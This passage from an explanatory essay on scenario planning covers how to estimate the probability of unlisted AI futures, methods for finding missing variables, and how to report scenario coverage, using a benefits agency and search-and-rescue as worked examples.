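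Mossel and Ohannessian show only that the relative error has a small probability of exceeding a small threshold at arbitrarily large sample sizes, so typical errors needn't be large. They use values of about one in ten thousand for both the probability and the threshold, and didn't try hard to find higher ones. They note that earlier work on the Good–Turing estimate had focused on absolute error, which made the estimate look good. A planner who only wants to know whether the missing mass is nearer 5% or 50% could get a good answer from enough random draws.

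Rare catastrophes need the stricter standard of relative accuracy. A planner would treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of an unlisted disaster very differently from a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance, yet the two differ by less than 0.1 percentage points. With 40 scenarios, the Good–Turing estimate can only move in steps of 2.5 percentage points, which is too coarse to distinguish them.

The estimate does succeed in relative terms when the expected number of types seen exactly once grows without limit as the sample grows. This condition holds for *heavy-tailed* distributions, which have many rare types whose probabilities fall off slowly, but not when each type is half as likely as the one before. Words in a language are the standard example of a heavy tail, and language programs have long used the Good–Turing estimate for word sequences that never occurred in their training text. *On consistent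 estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) gives a simpler proof of the impossibility and describes the same exception for heavy tails.

An analyst has to assume something about the shape of a distribution before estimating its rare part. Millions of past sentences can support that assumption for words, but there is no such record for kinds of AI future. The analyst would also have to assume whether the tail is heavy, which is a large part of what they wanted to find out.

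### What does "something else" predict?

Economists and philosophers have asked whether the catch-all should have a probability at all. The economist George Shackle, writing in the mid-twentieth century, called the catch-all the *residual hypothesis*. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so anyone who assigns them to a list of outcomes must either claim that the list is complete or give some of the total to the residual. Shackle thought people facing a truly new situation had no basis for either choice.

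G. L. S. Shackle's alternative to probability was to measure how surprised a person would be by each outcome, from not at all to as surprised as if they had thought it impossible. These degrees of *potential surprise* don't have to add up to a fixed total. A planner can say that neither fast progress, nor slow progress, nor something unlisted would be surprising, and can add a new future to the list without changing the ratings of the others. But two unsurprising futures may still differ greatly in probability, and a planner with a limited budget needs to know which deserves more of it.

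The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony described the same problem in his 1970 essay on scientific inference. He used the term *catch-all hypothesis* for the claim that none of the specific theories proposed is true. Scientists who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule need to know how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis. They can get that probability from a specific theory but not from the catch-all, because it is a collection of theories that nobody has stated.

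Suppose a forecaster gives 45% to slow AI progress, 45% to fast progress and 10% to something else. A leading developer then halts its own training, which the forecaster thought had a 2% chance under slow progress and a 10% chance under fast. If x is the chance of such a halt under "something else", the catch-all's new probability is

0.10x / (0.10x + 0.45 × 0.02 + 0.45 × 0.10) = 0.10x / (0.10x + 0.054)

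The catch-all's updated probability depends on x, the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true. It is 4% if x is 2%, 48% if x is 50%, and 65% if x is 100%. Without some idea of what the unlisted futures are like, the forecaster can't tell whether the evidence makes the catch-all less likely than before or makes it the most likely option. The comparison between the listed futures doesn't depend on x, so fast progress is now five times as likely as slow progress in every case. The soundness formula for models has a similar problem, since it requires the probability of an event if the model is wrong.

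In some cases, people know x. When someone goes missing in the woods, search planners divide the area into segments and estimate the probability that the person is in each. They also give a probability to the "rest of the world", meaning everywhere outside the search area. Hill (2012) explains in *Cognition in the woods* that planners update these probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever a search finds nothing. A search inside the area is certain to find nothing if the person is outside it, so each failed search makes the rest of the world more probable. Planners are trained to watch this probability and extend the search area when it grows.

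The starting figure then affects how soon the planners act. Suppose each search of the whole area has a 50% chance of finding a person who is there. If the planners start with 17% for the rest of the world, three failed searches raise it to 62%. If they start with 5%, it takes five failed searches to reach about the same level. According to Hill, the most common reason for a long delay in finding someone is that the person had left the search area and the planners hadn't extended it soon enough.

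Hill suspected that planners assign too little probability to the rest of the world for the reasons that support theory describes. He tested this on 32 men with experience of search planning, who saw a map and read about a fictional missing deer hunter. At first they gave the rest of the world 17% on average. Half of them then considered five ways the hunter could have left the area, and their average rose from 19% to 22%. The other half considered five segments inside the area, and their average fell from 16% to 14%. The difference between the groups was statistically significant but small, and only 11 of the 32 raised their estimate for the possibility they had broken down. Listing examples may therefore be a weak remedy, at least among people with training in the task.

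Scenario planners are worse off than these searchers because a search plan can fail visibly within a day, while a broad scenario such as "fast progress" can fit almost any news. Planners could still borrow part of the method by writing down in advance what each scenario rules out. If events that every scenario ruled out keep happening, the catch-all has become more probable, though nobody can calculate by how much.

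### When someone thinks of a new future

Eventually somebody names a possibility that was in the catch-all, and the planner has to revise the other probabilities. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed *reverse Bayesianism*, a rule under which the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities when people become aware of new ones.

If a forecaster gives 60% to fast progress and 40% to slow, and then learns that an international ban could stop progress, the rule doesn't determine how likely the ban is. But if the forecaster gives the ban 10%, fast and slow progress fall to 54% and 36%, still in the ratio of 3 to 2. A forecaster who had kept 10% for "something else" from the start could take the ban's share from that 10% and leave the 54% and 36% unchanged.

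In later work, Karni and Vierø model people who can anticipate discovering something new. The model requires both a probability of discovery and a value for the unknown outcome. Two people who agree on the probability may choose differently because one dreads surprises and the other looks forward to them.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson objected in 2021 that a new possibility can change the relative probabilities of the old ones. In one of their examples, a person sees their partner enter a friend's house on an evening when the partner had claimed to be working late, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party. The visit is now weaker evidence of an affair, so an affair should become less likely relative to the idea that the two are just good friends. Reducing the probability of each old explanation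 in equal proportion would miss this change.

The same thing can happen with AI forecasts. Suppose a forecaster put the odds of fast rather than slow progress at 3 to 2 because of a jump in test scores. A colleague then points out that the test questions may have leaked into the training data, which the forecaster had never considered. A leak would produce the same jump under slow progress, so the odds should move back towards what they were before the scores came out. Reverse Bayesianism would keep them at 3 to 2. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the odds should stay the same when the new possibility has no bearing on how the old ones compare, but people can judge whether it does only after they have thought of it.

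Reserving a share of probability for the catch-all protects the listed probabilities if new futures take their share from that reserve, but not if a new idea changes the meaning of old evidence. In the 2020 survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the single hostile system since their first year in the field. The organisers suggest that other scenarios may have gained probability at its expense, but some respondents may also now see the original argument differently.

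### Choosing with a rough figure

The best available basis for a catch-all probability is how often similar past sets, made with similar effort, left out what later happened. It is hard to decide which past sets are comparable. The Danish team's analysis missed about 10% of the known hazards, but that figure is no guide to how much a set of AI scenarios leaves out.

The AI survey allows a rough check. Its organisers say that almost all its scenarios, except the one about a single hostile system, had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. If a 2016 questionnaire had offered only that scenario and "other", "other" would have needed more than 80% to match the average answers of 2020, which gave the hostile system 15% to 18%. This only compares older opinions with newer ones, since no catastrophe has shown which were right, and some of the later scenarios were circulating before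 they became prominent. Still, it makes a catch-all of 1% or 2% for AI futures hard to defend. A wide range, such as 10% to 50%, would reflect the uncertainty better than a single number.

A range can be enough for a decision. Let c be the probability of the catch-all, and suppose plan A is better than plan B by an average of L across the listed futures. Plan B is then the better choice overall only if its average advantage in the unlisted futures exceeds

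L × (1 − c) / c

The benefits agency from the earlier example expects to gain 2.5 million a year by handing its payments over to AI systems, compared with keeping its staff. If c is 5%, keeping the staff is better only if its average advantage in unlisted futures is more than 47.5 million. The threshold falls to 10 million if c is 20%, and to 3.75 million if c is 40%. The agency can't list those futures, but it can ask what would happen if its systems stopped working for any reason. Without staff, it might be unable to pay anyone for months, and the cost could well pass 10 million. But the agency also has to consider surprises that favour the handover, such as an epidemic that keeps its staff at home.

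This way of reasoning depends on features of the plans, such as how easily the agency could reverse them, and needs only a rough estimate of c. It works best when one plan is much easier to reverse than the other. If the plans are equally exposed to surprises, the catch-all gives no reason to prefer either, however probable it is.

People may also accept a higher estimate without changing what they do. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026), a study of travel choices, found that breaking a description into its components raised people's estimates of carbon dioxide emissions but had no direct effect on switching. An agency that raises its catch-all from 5% to 40% gains nothing unless it then reconsiders which plan to choose.

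## What widens the list of variables, and does it work?

A planner can also try to shrink a large catch-all by thinking of some of the futures in it and adding variables for them. Several groups have designed procedures for this, but there is little evidence on how well they work. Researchers have counted 23 ways to create scenarios and have tested few of them, so most of what is known about a procedure comes from its designers.

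### Seeds, storylines and feedback

E. Anders Eriksson helped to design Scenario Diversity Analysis, which spreads a set of scenarios over whatever variables the analyst supplies. Six years later, in *Ensuring representativity of scenario sets*, Eriksson, Hallding and Skånberg (2022) presented a method that also deals with finding the variables. They aim to turn important unknown unknowns into known ones that people can analyse before making long-term investments. The method, called structural variables intuitive logics, came out of a project on geopolitics and sustainability.

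They start by criticizing the scenario matrix, the two-axis technique behind the IPCC's four storylines of 2000. One weakness is that a group fixes both axes before anyone writes a story, and everything else has to fit around them. If an AI workshop chose pace and control as its axes, the writer of each story would decide how reliable the systems are, probably without realizing it.

Eriksson and colleagues give each small team of experts a *seed*, a well-defined starting point for one scenario. The team invents a chain of events that makes sense of the seed, works out the resulting state of the world, and keeps developing both. The team models the end state with an influence diagram, whose arrows show what affects what and can form loops. A future whose parts reinforce one another can last, which makes it more useful for judging a long-term investment.

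Suppose a team gets the seed "slow, concentrated, reliable" and has to explain why slow progress would leave only a few actors in control. The team imagines that, after an accident, a government licenses only two companies to train large models. Inspections slow everyone down and keep rivals out. The two companies spend their profits on reliability, and voters support keeping the licences because of the companies' good record. The story now depends on who can grant or withdraw a licence, which none of the three variables covers.

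An earlier Swedish study, *The global context for Swedish steel industry in 2050* (Hallding, Carlsen and colleagues, 2015), shows one way to choose seeds. Thirty experts spent a day grouping the forces that might affect the industry into 21 clusters, and kept the 12 they thought most important and uncertain. A smaller team reworked these into 14 variables with two to four states each, which gives 746,496 combinations. Cross-impact balance analysis left 17 that were fully consistent, and the team chose four well-spread ones as seeds.

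Even this long list from a large group has a gap that is easy to see now. Its only variable for digital technology is whether ideas and inventions are open to all or controlled by big corporations and states. A 2050 in which AI systems do most of the industry's engineering and office work fits either value of that variable. Writing a story from one of the four seeds could have exposed the gap, but only if the story happened to involve AI.

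Seeds also don't vary what the stories have in common. *Sweden in a World of Growing Uncertainties* (Hallding, Eriksson and colleagues, 2013) describes four contrasting futures for 2050, all of which open with economic imbalances, financial crises and weakening international institutions in the years to 2020. The set therefore tests Swedish policy against only one version of the first seven years.

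Eriksson, Hallding and Skånberg report that diverse seeds led to distinctive scenarios. However, they were judging their own workshops, and distinctive scenarios can still all leave out the same variable. A proper test would give the same question to other teams using a matrix, and count how many variables each group found that changed the ranking of some plan. The Danish distillation study is still the closest thing to a measurement. Its team found more disturbances after adding a printed list of possible causes.

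Prompts of that kind take little effort to use. In *Augmenting the intuitive logics scenario planning method for a more comprehensive analysis*, Derbyshire and Wright (2016) argue that standard scenario planning concentrates on what Aristotle called efficient causes, the actions or events that bring something about. One company overtaking its rivals would be an efficient cause of concentrated control over AI. Aristotle also asked what a thing is made of, what form it has and what it is for. Here, those questions lead to the supply of chips and electricity, the law on who may own or license a model, and what the people in control want. Each of these could be added as a variable to the list of three, which currently includes none of them.

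### Giving up plausibility

In *Three experiments*, Ilmola and Rovenskaya (2016) tried three methods for use when people do not know what they do not know: structural scenarios, shock scenarios with a portfolio of actions, and a simulation of many interacting agents. Their main finding is that planners have to relax the demand for plausibility and focus on futures people consider improbable.

This goes against normal practice, since both Scenario Diversity Analysis and Johansen's grid begin by discarding combinations. If Johansen's group had relaxed its judgement of what Russia could do, it would have kept its scenarios of regime change in Norway, but it would also have had more combinations and fewer reasons to prefer any of them. A workable compromise is to keep the discarded combinations in a separate file and use them to look for missing variables, but not to choose between plans.

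Ilmola and Rovenskaya say that their approach challenges existing perceptions and gives people more mental models of the future. More models are welcome, but nobody has shown that they match later events better. Outsiders would also struggle to rerun the simulation, since a catalogue of such simulations lists its software platform but no code.

### Starting from a plan's failure

Another way to find variables is to ask what would make a plan fail. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed *assumption-based planning* for the United States Army and published it in 1993. Planners list the plan's assumptions and pick out those that are both load-bearing, meaning the plan would have to change if they failed, and vulnerable, meaning events within the planning period could make them fail. For each one, they identify signposts that the assumption is weakening, actions that would protect it, and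 actions that would prepare for its failure.

The benefits agency considering handing its payments over to AI systems might list four assumptions: the supplier will keep its price, the systems will keep running, the law will go on allowing automated decisions, and former staff would come back if asked. Supposing the first is false reveals the difference between company and government control, which the three variables had hidden. The method is good at finding such differences because it starts from payoffs, so any variable it finds matters to at least one plan, unlike many of those a brainstorm produces.

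The weakness of this method is that planners can only negate assumptions they notice. The agency's planners may not think to write "the country will be at peace", for the same reason that nobody put it in the stories. The number of tests also grows quickly if assumptions can fail together. Ten assumptions give ten single failures and 45 pairs.

Scenario discovery, the simulation method that uses "coverage" in its own sense, automates the search. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) describes it as working backwards from outcomes, such as a plan's failure, to the inputs that could cause them. Nobody has to agree in advance on which inputs matter or how likely they are. Carlsen and colleagues tried their combination of weak points and diversity on climate-resilient infrastructure in the Volta, Orange and Zambezi basins.

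The algorithm can find combinations of inputs that its users didn't expect, but only from inputs already in the model. Ter Horst and colleagues test algorithms on artificial data in which they know the shape of the region to be found, and they make the task harder by adding variables that have no effect. This tests whether an algorithm can ignore irrelevant variables, but not what happens when a relevant one is missing.

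Real cases can sometimes reveal a variable missing from the list. Suppose twenty agencies have handed over their payments under conditions that the list codes as fast, concentrated and reliable, and the handover went well in eleven and badly in nine. Something not on the list probably separates the two groups, and someone can ask the agencies what it was. This comparison isn't possible for the larger effects of advanced AI because there aren't enough real cases.

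### Shocks and changed rules

Planners can also disturb a scenario from outside and see what fails. In 2011 IIASA, a research institute in Austria, worked with 20 partners on seven shocks that might hit Finland. It defined a shock as a disturbance from outside a system, with effects that could be good or bad. In *7 Shocks and Finland*, Casti and Ilmola (2012) call the shocks tools for finding where the country needs resilience, and warn against reading them as fully developed studies. This use is sensible because a story about a failed payment system can show that shops hold no cash, and they will have the same problem if payments fail for a reason nobody listed.

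Ross, whose method draws new tables of experts' scores, also gives planners a way to distinguish a temporary disturbance from a lasting change. Ross defines a variable's *consistency margin* as the score of its chosen state minus the highest score among the alternatives. In the earlier cross-impact example, with fast progress and unreliable systems, concentrated control scores 2 and dispersed control scores 1, so a world with dispersed control has a margin of 1 − 2 = −1 on that variable.

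Suppose someone leaks a leading company's model, which adds 2 to dispersed control for a single period. The margin becomes 3 − 2 = +1, and control disperses. In the next period the extra 2 is gone, the margin returns to −1, and control becomes concentrated again. Suppose instead that governments make companies publish their models, so that fast progress promotes dispersed control by 2 and no longer promotes concentration. Dispersed control then scores 3 against 0 for concentration, and it lasts. A chart showing only the range of outcomes would include "dispersed" in both cases, so a planner could not tell from it whether to prepare for a temporary change or a lasting one.

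Ross runs the model in four ways: with a one-off shock, with a different fixed table of scores, with tables drawn at random, and, for comparison, with random disturbances alone. In his illustration, the runs with a different table also have different shocks, so their results can't be attributed to the table. He adds that the share of runs ending in a given state is not a probability, and describes this kind of model as expert judgement on a "thin cross-impact scaffold".

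Modellers usually feed each scenario's inputs into the same equations, so variables affect one another in the same way in every scenario. Using a transport model as their example, Eriksson, Carlsen and Dreborg (2015), in *Scenario systems for addressing planning situations*, similarly propose that each scenario should also multiply the model's parameters. In an AI model, cheaper computing might greatly increase the use of AI in one scenario and hardly affect it in another, where the public has turned against AI. Multipliers change how strongly variables affect one another, but modellers still have to write an equation for anything the model leaves out, such as a war.

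### Several teams, several lists

Since one group's list reflects that group, several teams could each make their own, without conferring, and code the same stories with it. Suppose the four best-spread AI scenarios are these:

- **Fast, concentrated, reliable.** A government gives its tax offices and police dependable AI systems that work separately, and its leader uses them to stay in power after losing an election.
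- **Fast, dispersed, unreliable.** Hundreds of companies release error-prone trading agents that set one another off.
- **Slow, concentrated, unreliable.** One company sells hospitals a diagnostic system that makes mistakes and barely improves.
- **Slow, dispersed, reliable.** Town councils gradually adopt dependable systems that arrange services with one another.

The original team scores the four stories on pace, control and reliability. A team of political scientists instead scores them on whether the great powers are at peace or war, whether voters can remove those in power, and whether institutions still depend on people's work. It codes the first story as peaceful, with a leader whom voters cannot remove and institutions that no longer need people. It codes the other three identically, as peaceful, with leaders whom voters can remove and institutions that still depend on people's work.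 A team of engineers uses three other variables: whether governments or companies run the AI systems, whether the systems work alone or together, and whether developers continue or halt training, though nobody halts it in any of the stories.

| Who chose the variables | Pairs filled | Cells filled | D, with w = 0.5 (best possible: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 12 of 12 | 4 of 8 | 2 |
| Political scientists | 6 of 12 | 2 of 8 | 0.5 |
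| Engineers | 8 of 12 | 4 of 8 | 1.17 |

The useful finding is that the set has no war and no halt in training, which an average of the three pair scores (72%) would not show. Comparing the lists also shows that both scenarios with reliable systems are about governments and both with unreliable systems are about companies, so a plan that does well whenever systems are reliable has only been tested with governments in charge. An overlap like this is unavoidable with four scenarios, because they can be split two against two in only three ways. Pace, control and reliability use all three, so any other variable that splits the set evenly must coincide with one of them.

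Separate lists also give a rough estimate of how many variables all the teams missed. If one team names 12 variables, another names 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the first team found 60% of the second team's variables. If it also found 60% of all the variables, the total is 12/0.6 = 20. The two teams together named 16, so they missed about 4. But teams that read the same papers overlap more than independent teams, which makes this estimate too low. An organiser can reduce the overlap by varying the teams' professions and methods. For example, FoAM's *Scenario methods* distinguishes exploratory scenarios from normative ones, which start from a desired future and work out how to get there. A team that works backwards may find obstacles that a team working forwards would miss.

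Anyone can lower a score by adding variables that don't matter, such as the colour of the robots. The organiser can guard against this by asking each team to name two plans whose ranking depends on each variable it adds. For example, the political scientists could point out that an appeals process run by officials is worth having only as long as voters can remove the people who appoint those officials.

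### Language models as a source of variables

Language models could replace the teams, and they can produce a hundred variables in a minute. GESDA's *Scenarios and foresight* mentions machine learning as a possible aid to creating unorthodox narratives. Some researchers already use AI later in the process. For example, the data behind Ross's illustration came from AI-simulated panels of experts.

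Tests of variety have been discouraging so far. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a language model generate 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics, and removing duplicates left only about 200 per topic. Yet experts who read a selection without knowing the source rated the AI ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, so a model can evidently produce novel ideas and still repeat itself often.

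Switching to another company's model helps less than one might hope. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to people and a range of language models, and found that the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues put open-ended questions to more than 70 models and found that each model repeats itself and that different models give similar answers. Five models are therefore much less independent than five separate teams, and their agreement that a list is complete is weak evidence that it is.

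None of these tests involved scenario variables, and newer models may do better. There is also reason to expect some benefit, because several of the AI futures that reached the published lists late had already been in print for years. A model trained on a large share of published text could retrieve an idea that few people repeat, if its users keep asking after it gives the popular answers.

It may be more promising to give the model the scenarios and ask which assumptions they all share. People find these hard to spot because they hold the same assumptions themselves. A model can list a hundred or more, such as elections, a working electricity grid and peace. Most will be useless, and people will have to pick out the few that would change a decision. A workshop could test in an afternoon whether the model finds more of those few than an outside reader does, by giving both the same scenarios.

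### Plans that survive an omission

Even the best list of variables will leave something out, and planners will have to act anyway. In slides from 2015, Eriksson and colleagues distinguish *static robustness*, where a plan already works in every future considered, from *adaptive robustness*, where the plan can be changed in time. In their example from the Swedish armed forces, one type of conflict arises in only one of four worlds and needs very expensive equipment that is useless in the other three. Buying the equipment now would be wasteful, and waiting is better if the warning would come early enough to respond.

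That condition is easy to check, but it can easily fail. If the benefits agency would need nine months to rehire and train its staff, and the supplier can raise its price at three months' notice, watching the supplier closely won't give the agency enough time to respond. The agency could negotiate a year's notice or keep a small team. Suppose the team costs 0.4 million a year and cuts the cost of a long outage from 12 million to 2 million. It pays for itself if the annual chance of such an outage is above 4%, whether the cause is a price dispute, a war or something nobody has thought of. The team would not help against a harm that arrives without warning and cannot be undone.

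Governments already do some of this monitoring. According to the *Government Report on the Future*, all Finnish ministries jointly monitor the operating environment as part of their official duties, alongside four scenarios for 2045. FFRC's *Future shock for Finland and EU* (2026) proposes an early warning system with headings such as politics, technology, the environment and values. People who monitor by headings tend to notice what fits the headings, so it helps to keep a log of events that were hard to classify. Two or three similar entries are a good reason to add a variable.

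Planners should also set a date for revising the list, whether or not anything has happened by then. They tend to put this off because a new variable lowers the old score and makes last year's work look worse. For AI, a yearly revision is probably too slow. When the list changes, planners should recode the old scenarios. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a better score comes from better scenarios or from an easier list.

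### What to publish with a score

Engineers who test self-driving cars have a similar problem, and some report their results more carefully than scenario planners do. *Scenario-Representativeness Checking*, from the Austrian research institute AIT, describes an estimate of the probability that a random situation on the road fits one of the catalogued scenarios. The estimate comes with a confidence level and a statement that it holds relative to how the data were recorded. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares the features of test scenarios with those of the conditions a car will meet, and treats the true distribution of those conditions as unknown. Scenario planners have no recorded data from the future, but they can state what their coverage estimates are relative to.

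A coverage score should come with the variables, their states, the date, and the candidates that the group rejected, with the reason for each. The reasons matter because "we assumed this would stay constant" is very different from "this would not affect the decision". Hallding and colleagues' account of the steel workshop names the 12 clusters that the experts kept but not the nine that they dropped, which a sceptical reader would want to check first. *Transparent scenario development* argues more generally that step-by-step procedures let people who did not take part assess how a group built and selected its scenarios. People who take over somebody else's set need this information most, and *Designing solutions for uncertain futures* offers them a quality checklist.

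Finally, the score needs company. The 20 versions published with *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* let a reader see which results survive a change of variables. A small workshop can do the same in a paragraph:

> In October 2026, these four scenarios covered all 12 pairs of states for pace, control and reliability, and 4 of the 8 combinations of all three. Two other teams chose their own variables, and the scenarios cover 6 of 12 pairs for one team's variables and 8 of 12 for the other's. Every scenario assumes peace between the great powers and no halt in training. The teams considered including the supply of chips but left it out because it did not change the ranking of the two plans being compared. They will revise the list of variables in April 2027, or earlier if something happens that the variables cannot describe.
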